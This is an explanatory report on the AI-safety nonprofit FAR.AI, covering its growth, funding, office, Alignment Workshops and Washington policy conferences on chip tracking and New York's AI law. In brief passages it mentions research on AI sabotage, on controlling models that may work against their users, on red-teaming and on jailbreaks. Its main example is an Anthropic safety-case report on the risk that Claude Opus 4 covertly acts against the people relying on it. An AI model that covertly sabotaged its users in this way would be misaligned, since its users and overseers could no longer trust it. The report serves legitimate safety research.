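# FAR.AI in 2024 and 2025: Events, Policy Work and New Research Programs

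## How FAR.AI grew: staff, money and the Berkeley office

FAR.AI is an American nonprofit that researches AI safety, or how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. It also runs conferences, a shared office and a grant program for others in the field. Adam Gleave, a machine-learning researcher, and Karl Berzins founded it in July 2022 under the name Fund for Alignment Research; "alignment" means making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. At first it was not a separate legal entity. Another charity, Players Philanthropy Fund, acted as its fiscal sponsor, receiving its donations and paying its bills. FAR.AI became a separate charity in October 2022, as it explains in *We are committed to transparency*.

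By the end of 2023, FAR.AI had 12 full-time staff and had produced 13 papers. It had opened an office in downtown Berkeley that March, which had about 40 members by the end of the year, and FAR.AI's events had reached more than 160 machine-learning researchers. These figures come from FAR.AI's own *What's New at FAR.AI*. Much of the public record on the organization consists of its newsletters and job advertisements, and the main outside checks are tax filings and funders' databases.

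In the same account, FAR.AI said it looks for research projects that are too large for one academic or independent researcher and that companies have no commercial reason to take on. It also said that it runs several lines of work at once and scales up the promising ones, while other safety labs bet on a single direction. In 2023 it worked on robustness (how well a system keeps behaving as intended when someone tries to make it fail), better ways of learning what people want from their feedback, and model evaluation. Because these projects are large and companies will not pay for them, FAR.AI needs a lot of money from donors.

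FAR.AI became known for its research on KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. FAR.AI's researchers and their collaborators showed that amateurs could beat such programs by exploiting a blind spot that human players do not have. In 2024, FAR.AI tried to remove the blind spot with extra training against such attacks and with different network designs.

### From 12 staff to more than 50

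In 2023, FAR.AI's team consisted of Gleave as chief executive, Berzins as chief operating officer, five technical staff, three people in operations and one and a half in communications. The operations team also ran the office and the events. FAR.AI wanted to hire up to five more technical staff within a year but had secured funding for only one or two.

In 2024 FAR.AI hired Lindsay Murachver and Vael Gates, who led that year's two Alignment Workshops, as Gleave reported in *FAR.AI 2024 Year in Review* (2024). FAR.AI reported 22 employees on its 2024 tax return, according to Siviq, a website that republishes nonprofits' filings. That figure counts everyone who drew wages at any point during the year, including at least one person who worked for a separate project that FAR.AI sponsored.

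Research hiring picked up in 2025. In *FAR.AI 2025 Q2*, Gleave (2025) welcomed Lars Yencken as head of engineering, Kellin Pelrine as a research scientist and James Collins as a research engineer. FAR.AI listed "25+ staff" in its job advertisement *People Operations Generalist* and "30+ staff" in a later one, *Co-working Space Manager*, which closed on 30 September 2025.

That autumn, FAR.AI planned to double its whole team within 18 months (*Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, 2025). In January 2026, it planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 "over the next year" (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026).

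The target for the whole team, which was to double from a little over 30 to a little over 60 by the spring of 2027, looks within reach. *Meet the people behind FAR.AI* listed 43 staff in July 2026, and the advertisement *Research Engineer*, online in November 2026, gave a figure of "50+ staff". The research target looks harder. The July list had 20 people under technical staff, including a project manager and a policy researcher, so the group had grown by about five in half a year, when the plan was to add fifteen over the full year. At that pace it would reach about 25 by January 2027. The later figure of more than 50 covers all staff, so it is possible that research hiring sped up in the second half of 2026. FAR.AI opened its first office abroad in July 2026 (*FAR.AI Establishes First International Office in Singapore*, 2026), and it now recruits researchers there as well as in Berkeley.

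Some of the hiring only replaced people who left. The 2024 tax return includes a research scientist, a research engineer and the director of the Berkeley office among the best-paid staff. All three were missing from the July 2026 list, as were two of the people FAR.AI had welcomed the previous autumn.

Around the turn of 2026, Berzins became president and Vits Voronkov took over as chief operating officer, as FAR.AI announced in its newsletter *From Discovery to Deployment*. By the summer, Boston Nyer had replaced Voronkov. Nyer had earlier run business operations at the charity evaluator GiveWell, according to his staff profile, *Boston Nyer*. The board had the same three members in July 2026 as in 2024 (Gleave, Lawrence Chan and Sawyer Bernath), although FAR.AI had appealed for new board members in its newsletters of late 2024 and mid-2025. That is a small board for an organization that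 now has tens of millions of dollars in commitments.

### One large funder

Most of FAR.AI's funding with a publicly known source came from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. It recommends grants, and the foundation Good Ventures supplies much of the money. Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — General Support (2022)* dates the first general grant to December 2022, two months after FAR.AI incorporated. In 2023, Open Philanthropy gave smaller sums for the office, a workshop and running costs.

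In 2024 the funder began paying for the parts of FAR.AI separately and for several years at a time. Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — AI Field Building* covers FAR.Futures, which runs events and outreach, and Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — General Support (2024)* covers running costs. Another grant, which Good Ventures describes as a three-year commitment, paid for the Berkeley office. The largest award that year was money for FAR.AI to give away, listed as *FAR AI — AI Safety Regranting* on Longterm Wiki, a website that copies grant records. The site also lists, in rounded figures, two 2025 grants that are much larger than most earlier ones.

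In July 2024 Open Philanthropy awarded $2.4 million for outside researchers whom Ethan Perez, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, would mentor. It later cut the award to $680,000, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Alignment Research Projects (July 2024)*.

| Date | Amount | Term, where stated | Purpose | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | $464,000 | | Research on misalignment in language models | Longterm Wiki |
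| December 2022 | $625,000 | | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| March 2023 | $280,000 | | FAR.Labs, the Berkeley office | Open Philanthropy |
| July 2023 | $460,000 | | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| 2023 | $166,500 | | Two-day alignment workshop | Open Philanthropy |
| January 2024 | $645,750 | | Projects under Perez | Open Philanthropy |
| April 2024 | $1.8 million | Two years | FAR.Futures | Open Philanthropy |
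| April 2024 | $2.16 million | Three years | General support | Good Ventures |
| 2024 | $1.7 million | Three years | FAR.Labs | Good Ventures |
| June 2024 | $12 million | | Grants to other researchers | Longterm Wiki |
| July 2024 | $680,000 | | Projects under Perez | Longterm Wiki |
| April 2025 | $6.7 million | | Field-building | Longterm Wiki |
| September 2025 | $29 million | | Research and field-building | Longterm Wiki |

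These grants add up to about $57 million, and nearly two-thirds of it dates from 2025. ("Field-building" is work that brings people, money and contacts into a research field, as opposed to doing the research.)

In January 2026, FAR.AI reported that it had received over $30 million in funding commitments during 2025. It named five principal supporters: Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the AI Safety Fund. It did not say how much each had committed.

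Coefficient Giving's two 2025 grants allow a rough estimate of its share. They total about $35.7 million, which is already more than the headline figure. If FAR.AI counted both, and would have written "over $40 million" had the total reached that level, Coefficient Giving supplied around nine-tenths of the money or more. FAR.AI may have counted only the September grant, since it first spoke of having "just raised over $30M" that autumn. In that case the share is between 72% and 97%, depending on how far the total exceeded $30 million. Either way, the other four supporters together gave a minor part.

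Counting funders from tax returns can mislead in the same way. Grantable's *Far Ai Inc*, which compiles grants that funders reported to the US tax authority, lists 14 funders and $31.5 million between 2022 and 2025. But about four-fifths of that money passed through National Philanthropic Trust and Silicon Valley Community Foundation, two charities that forward money for donors who need not be named. Open Philanthropy was probably the donor behind at least one of these grants, since the community foundation's 2022 grant was $625,000, the same amount Open Philanthropy had recommended that December.

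In *From Discovery to Deployment*, the newsletter that announced its new chief operating officer, FAR.AI wrote that it was still "actively seeking to diversify our support" beyond the usual funders of AI safety. Broader support would make it more stable, because a single change of strategy at Coefficient Giving could undo most of its expansion. It would also give FAR.AI more choice over its research. In autumn 2025, even with $30 million in new commitments, FAR.AI wrote that it could use up to $4 million more a year for areas that its existing donors did not cover, including technical governance, persuasion risks and red-teaming, which means attacking a system so that its makers can fix what fails. Red-teaming is some of FAR.AI's most visible work, and the same newsletter opened with its red-teaming of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

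FAR.AI's consulting policy caps revenue from for-profit AI developers, or from charities acting for them, at 10% of its annual total and requires it to disclose the share that such work makes up. FAR.AI was well below the cap in 2024, when services for all customers brought in less than 2% of its revenue. The policy sets no similar limit for a philanthropic donor. Company money can also reach FAR.AI indirectly through the AI Safety Fund, which has given it a grant. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all support the fund, together with several philanthropies, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The whole fund holds only a little over $10 million, so the grant cannot be a large part of FAR.AI's revenue.

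### Reading the 2024 accounts

FAR.AI's revenue tripled from $8.1 million in 2023 to $24.3 million in 2024, according to figures Siviq takes from FAR.AI's Form 990, the annual return that American charities file. Its spending also tripled, from $2.8 million to $8.6 million. Taken at face value, these figures mean that FAR.AI took in nearly three times what it spent in 2024.

Most of the gap comes from how charities record multi-year donations. When a donor firmly promises money over several years, a charity normally books the full amount in the first year. The unspent part counts as restricted assets, which the charity may use only for the purpose or period the donor chose. FAR.AI's restricted assets rose from $1.4 million to $14.8 million during 2024, which accounts for 85% of the year's $15.7 million surplus.

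Regranting, which means taking money from one funder to pass on to others, increases revenue further. The $12 million that Open Philanthropy gave for this purpose in June 2024 counts as FAR.AI's income, although FAR.AI cannot spend it on its own research. FAR.AI paid out only $1.46 million in grants that year. If the full $12 million was recorded in 2024, as the size of the restricted balance suggests, then revenue without it was about $12.3 million, which means it grew by roughly half over 2023 rather than tripling.

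Fiscal sponsorship also adds to FAR.AI's reported revenue. FAR.AI had once been sponsored itself, but in 2024 it sponsored the Safe AI Forum, which organizes meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The forum's donations and salaries therefore ran through FAR.AI's accounts. The return lists Conor McGurk as "Fiscally Sponsored Project Director", with total pay of about $165,000, but has no separate line for the forum's income, so outsiders can't subtract it from the total. The money for researchers under Perez also counts toward FAR.AI's revenue, though it paid for other people's projects.

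Spending is a better guide to FAR.AI's size than revenue. In 2024 FAR.AI spent $2.96 million on research, $1.96 million on events, $1.46 million on grants to others, $1.14 million on the Berkeley office and $1.09 million on administration. Research made up about a third of the total, slightly less than events and the office combined.

### Grants by nomination only

The regranting program pays academics and independent researchers to work on technical problems in AI safety. FAR.AI does not accept open applications because, according to *Grantmaking*, it has "limited evaluation capacity". It considers only researchers nominated by experts with a strong record. It also planned to publish open calls for proposals.

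The reason is plausible because FAR.AI had only 22 employees in the year it won the $12 million, and judging technical proposals takes time from the same researchers who write its papers. Nomination takes less of their time, but it tends to direct money to people whom established researchers already know, which conflicts somewhat with the aim of widening the field.

FAR.AI lists four grants under the program:

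- Nicholas Tomlin at UC Berkeley studies how to explain the decisions of superhuman systems, with chess and Go as test cases.
- Wenbo Guo at UC Santa Barbara is building automated tests that attack a language model both during training and after it.
- Ashwinee Panda at the University of Maryland works on alignment that survives jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) and later retraining.
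- Florian Tramèr at ETH Zurich has a broader project on several kinds of attack, such as poisoned training data and the theft of models.

The 2024 return lists the entire $1.46 million on a single line for Europe. Tramèr is the only one of the four at a European university, so his group probably received all or most of the first year's money.

### FAR.Labs

FAR.Labs is the shared office in downtown Berkeley. Organizations and individuals working on AI safety apply for membership, which includes desks, meeting rooms, call booths and catered meals. When FAR.AI described the office at the end of 2023, most members came from four anchor organizations, and the tenants included FAR.AI itself, the forecasting group AI Impacts and MATS, a program that trains new alignment researchers. Several independent researchers also had desks. The office is meant to help small groups learn from and support each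 other in their early stages.

A seminar has run every Wednesday since the first year. Speakers in 2024 included Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center for AI Safety, and senior safety researchers from large AI companies, including Anca Dragan, Rohin Shah and Sam Bowman. By autumn 2025 the program had moved partly toward policy. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute presented a proposal for a treaty on superintelligence, and Siméon Campos of SaferAI discussed the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. FAR.AI publishes recordings of many of the talks.

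The office also takes people without a permanent desk. It has a residency program for teams starting new organizations, hosts retreats, and lets selected Bay Area researchers work there part-time. FAR.AI counted over 1,000 visitor-days in 2024, an average of about four visitors per working day.

Membership has hardly changed. It was about 40 at the end of 2023 and 40 to 50 during 2024, and FAR.AI still gave "40+" in late 2026, by which time its own staff had quadrupled. These counts do not separate FAR.AI's employees from outside members, so the number of outside members could have fallen. Total membership could have stayed flat because the office was full and space in the city is expensive.

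Members' fees do not cover the cost of FAR.Labs, the Berkeley office, though FAR.AI hoped in 2023 that they eventually would. The office cost $1.14 million to run in 2024, or between $23,000 and $29,000 per member. FAR.AI earned $429,000 from all its services that year, so members' fees covered at most 38% of the cost. The three-year, $1.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving provides about $567,000 a year, about half the cost of the office.

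## The Alignment Workshops, from Vienna to San Diego

FAR.AI's main event series for researchers is the Alignment Workshop, a one- or two-day meeting where people from AI companies, universities, governments and nonprofits present and debate their work on alignment.

Researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, the University of Cambridge and New York University organized the first Alignment Workshop in San Francisco in February 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. It drew 80 machine-learning researchers, according to FAR.AI's list *Past Events*. FAR.AI has hosted the series since the second workshop, in New Orleans that December. *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023* (Tan, 2024) records 149 participants, 12 main presentations, 25 lightning talks and a keynote by Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks.

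### How the workshops run

Most of the workshops take place just before NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, the leading machine-learning conferences, so researchers can attend by arriving a day or two early. The timing also brings in people who did not attend the workshop. In Vienna, 129 people took part in the workshop, and around 250 came to an open social event afterwards. Nearly 100 joined an informal "unconference" the next day, according to *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024*.

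FAR.AI's staff design the agenda together with a small program committee, and they choose who may attend. Anyone can fill in the *FAR.AI Events Expression of Interest Form*, where applicants describe their experience, their goals and the biggest barriers to their safety research. On the form, FAR.AI tells applicants that events are invite-only and that they should not expect a reply.

The main talks alternate with lightning talks, which lasted five minutes each in Singapore. That workshop had more than 40 presentations in one day. San Diego's program also included group discussions and one-to-one meetings. FAR.AI publishes videos of many of the talks, but conversations can stay private. Under the rules in *London Alignment Workshop*, everything at the 2026 workshop in London was off the record unless a speaker or participant chose otherwise.

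The attendance figures for 2024 and 2025 come from FAR.AI's own accounts: the Vienna report, Tan's *Bay Area Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024), *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) and *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025).

| Place | Date | Attendance | Adjoining conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna | 21 July 2024 | 129 | ICML |
| Santa Cruz, California | 24–25 October 2024 | 160 | None |
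| Singapore | 23 April 2025 | Over 150 | ICLR |
| San Diego | 1–2 December 2025 | Over 300 | NeurIPS |

In *FAR.AI 2024 Year in Review*, FAR.AI called the Vienna and Santa Cruz meetings its "largest-ever" Alignment Workshops. That was true of Santa Cruz, but Vienna had 20 fewer participants than New Orleans. The claim would still be wrong if social events were counted, since more than 500 people attended the New Orleans social.

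San Diego was the largest workshop. Like New Orleans, it was held alongside NeurIPS, so the fairest comparison is between those two, and attendance doubled in the two years from one to the other. Attendance rose by about half between the two workshops held alongside ICML, Vienna in 2024 and Seoul in 2026. The series is growing, but more slowly than the jump from Singapore to San Diego suggests.

### From proposals to measurements

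In Vienna, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, criticized developers for building systems they do not understand and then trying to make them safe, which he compared to taming an alien technology. He wanted them to design systems to be safe from the start, with formal guarantees, as engineers do in aviation and nuclear power.

In his talk, Nicholas Carlini drew lessons for alignment from his own field, adversarial machine learning, which studies inputs designed to make a model fail. Researchers there had published thousands of papers over a decade and made little progress against such attacks. Carlini urged alignment researchers to choose their problems carefully and develop good ways of testing solutions, warning that they too could otherwise spend years on defenses that do not work.

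By the San Diego workshop, sixteen months later, speakers had much more evidence from models already in use. Sam Bowman of Anthropic described the company's pilot report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would commit sabotage by covertly acting against the people relying on it. The 60-page report took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and covered nine representative routes to catastrophic harm. FAR.AI calls it the first safety case from a leading AI company for this kind of risk. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Bowman said that working on a real deployment had exposed constraints that hypothetical exercises missed. Anthropic committed to similar reports for future models that advance the frontier.

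Anka Reuel of Stanford examined the measurements themselves. Her project BetterBench set out 46 good practices for benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. She found three recurring faults:

- Documentation is often too thin for others to reproduce a result.
- Many tests cannot separate a real difference between models from chance.
- Questions often fail to capture the ability that a test claims to measure.

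Reuel's example was GPQA, a science test on which a model's score of 87% had been taken as evidence of "graduate-level reasoning". The test has 448 multiple-choice questions in three subjects, and she argued that they do not test reasoning at all. Her criticism also applied to the opening talk by Gleave, the host, who had used GPQA Diamond, a subset of the test, as an example of rapid progress (*AI in 2025*, 2025). He acknowledged that scientists do not make discoveries by answering multiple-choice questions.

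Reuel's findings suggest that Carlini's advice was still hard to follow. Researchers now had many more results but could not always tell what they meant.

Two talks by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind show the shift most clearly. In Vienna, he argued that researchers could reverse-engineer a neural network and recover the algorithms it had learned in a form people can understand. In San Diego, he explained why his team had given up its more ambitious goals of this kind and now preferred methods it could check on current models against a concrete safety task. One reason was a case at Anthropic in which a simple way of adjusting a model's internal activity had worked better than complex methods.

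The change was not complete. Vienna already had a talk on tests for dangerous capabilities, and Bengio's keynote in San Diego proposed "Scientist AI", a system that would predict what will happen without pursuing goals of its own. He compared it to the laws of physics, which yield predictions but favor no outcome. Part of the plan is to rewrite the training data so that verified facts have a different form from people's claims. The system would then learn to predict what is true separately from what someone is likely to say, and Bengio argued that people could trust its confident answers.

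The idea has developed over several workshops. In New Orleans, Bengio spoke more generally about numerical safety guarantees based on probability theory. In Seoul in July 2026, Iulian Serban of LawZero, Bengio's organization, cited a recent paper from the group reporting that the system becomes more honest as it becomes more capable. Serban also said that the separation of intelligence from goals remains an assumption, according to *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026).

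The program probably changed mostly because of new models. Many findings that speakers discussed in San Diego concerned systems that did not exist in July 2024.

### What the meetings achieve

FAR.AI makes large claims for the series. Tan called the New Orleans workshop "a catalyst that brought AI alignment into the mainstream", and the evidence offered was the participants' seniority and positive feedback. FAR.AI used nearly the same sentence in its accounts of the Vienna, Santa Cruz and Singapore workshops, saying each had fostered "a stronger community committed to aligning AI with human values".

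Attendance shows that busy researchers think a workshop is worth a day or two, but it says nothing about what they do differently afterwards. The testimonials are weaker evidence than they look. FAR.AI's *Events* page had five in November 2026, and every one came from someone with a tie to the series or its host:

- Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind, who called the workshop her "go-to event in alignment", sat on the program committee for Santa Cruz and gave the first talk there.
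- Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin was on the committee for Vienna.
- Bengio has given several of the keynotes.
- Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, spoke in Seoul.
- James Fox works for Schmidt Sciences, one of FAR.AI's main funders.

They may all be right, and people who help with an event know it well, but they are not a sample of the attendees.

The best account from an ordinary participant is *My First AI Safety Workshop* (2026), about the London workshop. The writer, a newcomer from physics and industry, was studying whether methods for removing dangerous knowledge from a model remove it or only keep it out of the answers. The writer had three or four scheduled meetings a day and asked many people the same technical question. Two of them independently recommended the same researcher, who then criticized the project in as much detail as a reviewer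 would. Another participant suggested a collaboration.

The writer found the conversations more valuable than the talks. That makes sense because many of the talks are online, but the benefits of conversations are hard to document. The account was written in the same month as the workshop, too early to know whether the collaboration produced results.

Participants in other meetings describe something similar. After The Curve, a 2025 AI conference with 350 attendees, Second Thoughts' *Reflections on The Curve* collected short reflections from a few of them on what they had gained. They mentioned new insights and relationships, but according to the collection, nobody could have predicted the specifics. An organizer therefore cannot simply set a target beforehand and check whether the event met it.

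In its reports on the workshops from New Orleans to Seoul, FAR.AI does not trace any paper, collaboration or change of career to one of them, though it can still ask attendees later what came of them. The nearest example is a specialized workshop in Berkeley in April 2024 for scientists who had independently arrived at similar ideas about safety guarantees, which, according to FAR.AI, resulted in a joint position paper. The participants already agreed on a good deal, which makes a shared paper much easier to produce than at a general workshop for 300 people.

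FAR.AI seems to have noticed the gap. In autumn 2025 it advertised for an events strategist in *Senior Programs and Strategy Manager*, which listed helping with communications and reports as the only duty after an event. A 2026 version, Remotive's *Senior Programs & Strategy Manager @FAR.AI*, adds keeping groups of participants in contact and tracking which relationships and outputs deserve more work. The 2025 notice said that events "can also create new subfields", while the 2026 version says that they do, and that they "seed research collaborations".

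FAR.AI is well placed to test this, because it already asks applicants on its form what they hope to achieve and whether they currently do safety research. It could ask them again a year later and compare the people it invited with those it narrowly turned down. The invited group would probably have stronger records to begin with, so the comparison would be imperfect, but it would be far better evidence than testimonials.

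### Company staff and their critics in one room

Selecting attendees makes some useful meetings possible. In Singapore, Johannes Heidecke presented OpenAI's plan for managing severe risks on the same day that Mark Brakel gave a talk on the tactics large AI companies use to resist regulation. In San Diego, Reuel gave her talk on unreliable benchmarks and later moderated the closing panel of safety staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Employees can speak more freely when nobody will quote them. The newcomer in London also thought that the high bar for attendance created trust and made senior researchers more willing to talk.

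Only about 15% of those who applied from the newcomer's fellowship program received an invitation, although the fellowship accepts fewer than 1% of its applicants. Good researchers without the right contacts or publications could easily miss out.

The privacy also makes it hard for outsiders to judge the exchanges between companies and critics. The event page *San Diego Alignment Workshop* lists 32 recordings, which cover every main and lightning talk in FAR.AI's report. They do not include the sessions in which people with power over the field were most likely to face questions: the closing panel of company staff, a panel of major funders and a conversation with Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI.

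FAR.AI described itself in the 2025 job notice as a "trusted, neutral third party". It is independent of the AI companies, but their employees help shape the program. OpenAI and Anthropic each had someone on San Diego's five-person committee, and Google DeepMind had someone on the committees for Vienna, Santa Cruz and London. FAR.AI also said in the notice that its events contribute to its grantmaking. Its grants go only to researchers nominated by established experts, so missing a workshop could reduce a researcher's chance of getting one.

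There are good reasons to keep some conversations private, but weaker reasons to leave the panels unpublished, at least where the speakers would agree to be recorded.

### Two workshops a year, and more small ones

At the start of 2026, FAR.AI planned three Alignment Workshops for the year: London in March, Seoul in July and the Bay Area in "Winter 2026", according to *From Discovery to Deployment*. *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 200 people attended in London. Nearly 200 attended in Seoul. The Bay Area workshop was delayed, and in late November FAR.AI's events page listed the next workshop in the series for San Francisco on 24 and 25 April 2027. That leaves two workshops in 2026, the same number as in 2024 and in 2025.

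FAR.AI has expanded its events mainly by adding meetings other than the Alignment Workshops, and the 2026 job notice gives an estimate of more than a dozen events a year. The additions include policy conferences, a security forum in Paris, and specialized research workshops that FAR.AI hosted or co-hosted. These workshops covered safety guarantees (Berkeley, 2024), controlling AI systems that may work against their users (London, 2025, and Berkeley, 2026), verifying how companies develop AI (San Francisco, 2026) and new research directions (Cambridge, Massachusetts, 2026).

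The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also planned an invitation-only Alignment Conference in London for October 2025. *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference* (Irving, 2025) lists only the institute as organizer, so FAR.AI's role is unclear. To widen the field, the institute sought experts in complexity theory, learning theory and software verification, including people who had never worked on AI safety.

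## The Washington conference and the international dialogues

FAR.AI also holds events for people who make AI policy. The main one is Technical Innovations for AI Policy (TIAP), a conference that first took place in Washington, D.C., on 31 May and 1 June 2025. More than 150 people attended, according to FAR.AI's press release, *Technical Innovations for AI Policy* (2025). A later FAR.AI report, *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2025* (2025), wrongly dates the conference to April.

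According to its event page, *Technical Innovations for AI Policy*, the conference was for researchers and engineers, especially those who know hardware, and for policymakers who wanted to learn more. The sessions covered chip exports, data center security, energy, defense and the testing of AI models. FAR.AI paid for the event from its general funds and contributions from two individual donors.

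FAR.AI organized the conference with three policy institutions. The Foundation for American Innovation is a right-leaning technology think tank. Two former Clinton administration officials founded the Center for a New American Security, which works on defense. RAND is a nonpartisan research organization that has advised the US military since the 1940s.

The mix of co-hosts mattered because Republicans held the White House and both houses of Congress, while the two elected officials who gave keynotes, US Representative Bill Foster and New York Assembly member Alex Bores, are Democrats. If a Berkeley safety nonprofit had invited them on its own, it could easily have looked partisan. Having one conservative and two defense-minded co-hosts gave Republican staff less reason to stay away.

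Gleave opened the conference by arguing that people wrongly treat innovation and safety as opposites, and that "through technical innovation we can overcome this binary choice". He pointed to past inventions that had let policymakers solve seemingly intractable problems without giving up progress. The catalytic converter is one such invention, since it made cars cleaner without making people drive less.

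The argument works best when both sides agree that a danger exists but disagree about the trade-offs of preventing it. It helps less when they disagree about the danger itself, because no device will settle that for a skeptical legislator. Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University research group, listed three such disagreements in her talk: whether current methods will keep producing breakthroughs, how far AI can speed up AI research, and whether AI will remain a tool that people control.

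### Checking where a chip is

Foster's proposal for AI chips is a good test of Gleave's idea. The United States restricts sales of the most advanced chips to China, but it has little control over a chip once a buyer elsewhere has it, so a company in Southeast Asia can buy chips legally and pass them on. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reported that Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told senators in December 2026 that he believed computers containing his company's chips were being smuggled.

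Foster wants exported chips to prove where they are. The most technical way to do this is a "ping" test, which in outline works as follows:

1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a message containing a fresh random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key held in its hardware and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and because the number is new, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.
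3. The server times the round trip. Signals travel through fiber-optic cable at about 125 miles per millisecond, so a chip that answers within five milliseconds is at most about 310 miles away.
4. Other servers repeat the test, and the area where their circles overlap narrows down the location.

A smuggler can delay a chip's response, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster. A chip in Shanghai would need almost 40 milliseconds to respond to a server in Singapore, so it could not appear to be in a Singapore data center.

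The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would give the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on the chips the bill covers. A revised text from that July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), lists ping tests as one option among others, such as periodic inspections at the buyer's site and certificates from American companies that keep control of their own chips. These alternatives are easier to carry out, but an inspector can miss chips that leave the site between visits.

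Supporters make an argument very close to Gleave's. The Center for AI Safety, an advocacy and research nonprofit, says export officials have to choose between broad restrictions, which push foreign buyers toward Chinese chips, and looser rules, which let more chips leak to China. If officials could check where chips went, they could approve more sales.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster has since said that Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

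Nvidia itself weakened the objection on 30 November 2026 by announcing that it would require non-US cloud companies that rent out its chips to use its location-checking software, which already covered more than 100,000 chips. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date and that the signed reports the software relies on work only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Older chips would need some other check.

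Other objections concern what a working system could show. According to Voltgrid News, CSET estimates that ping tests are accurate to about 20 miles at best, because a stray delay of a third of a millisecond can cause an error of that size. That is too coarse to tell neighboring data centers apart but good enough to tell Malaysia from China, which is mostly what the export rules require. Well-resourced smugglers might also find ways to fake a location.

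Remote use is a bigger gap in location checks. A Chinese company can rent chips in a Malaysian data center, and every test will correctly place those chips in Malaysia. The checks therefore address smuggling but not rentals, for which Congress has been considering separate rules.

Foster also proposed at the conference that chips shut down unless someone periodically renews their license. This is a much stronger measure than a location check, which only gives officials information, because whoever issues the license could switch off a customer's computers. Foreign buyers would have good reason to worry about that.

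By early December 2026 the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March, a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In July senators planned to add it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the plan needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

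The chip requirement has a good chance of becoming law, because Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century. But it could still be removed. Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to remove a different chip measure from the previous year's bill. Faisal describes the current requirement as "location tracking or inventory monitoring". If that wording remains in the final bill, companies may be able to comply by counting chips, without using the technology Foster promoted.

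### The RAISE Act and the trouble with audits

Bores argued in his talk that state legislatures can respond to AI faster than Congress. He gave the example of his own Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which he said would require large AI companies to have safety plans and undergo outside audits. Both chambers of the New York legislature had passed it by July 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December.

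New York's AI safety law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers of these models with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, including registering with the state and publishing a safety framework. All developers of covered models must publish transparency reports and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The public may not learn much from the incident reports, because the state's public records law does not apply to them, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

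Outside audits seem to have been dropped from the New York law. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) does not list them among the main duties, and *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes the law and similar ones in California and Illinois in terms of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. If so, New York would rely mainly on what companies disclose about themselves, backed by fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

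The state is still building its capacity to enforce the law. Its new AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit in November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, warned at the conference against vague terms and goals in AI governance. She said that "auditing" covers hundreds of different efforts, and she called for independent oversight and specific measures tied to concrete goals. An auditor might check whether a company has a safety plan, whether its staff follow it, or whether its model is actually safe. A company could pass the first check with an unsafe model, so a legal duty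 to undergo audits might achieve little by itself.

Speakers took up the same problem at the second TIAP conference, which FAR.AI ran with the same three partners and which drew over 200 people to Washington on 30 and 31 March 2026. Anka Reuel, who had criticized benchmarks at the San Diego workshop, gave the example of an AI agent that screens people for government benefits, where a reported accuracy of 90% could mean a true figure anywhere from 72% to 100%. Ben Bucknall of the University of Oxford pointed out that outsiders cannot confirm which version of a model they are using, so an audit of one version is worth little if the company can quietly replace it with another.

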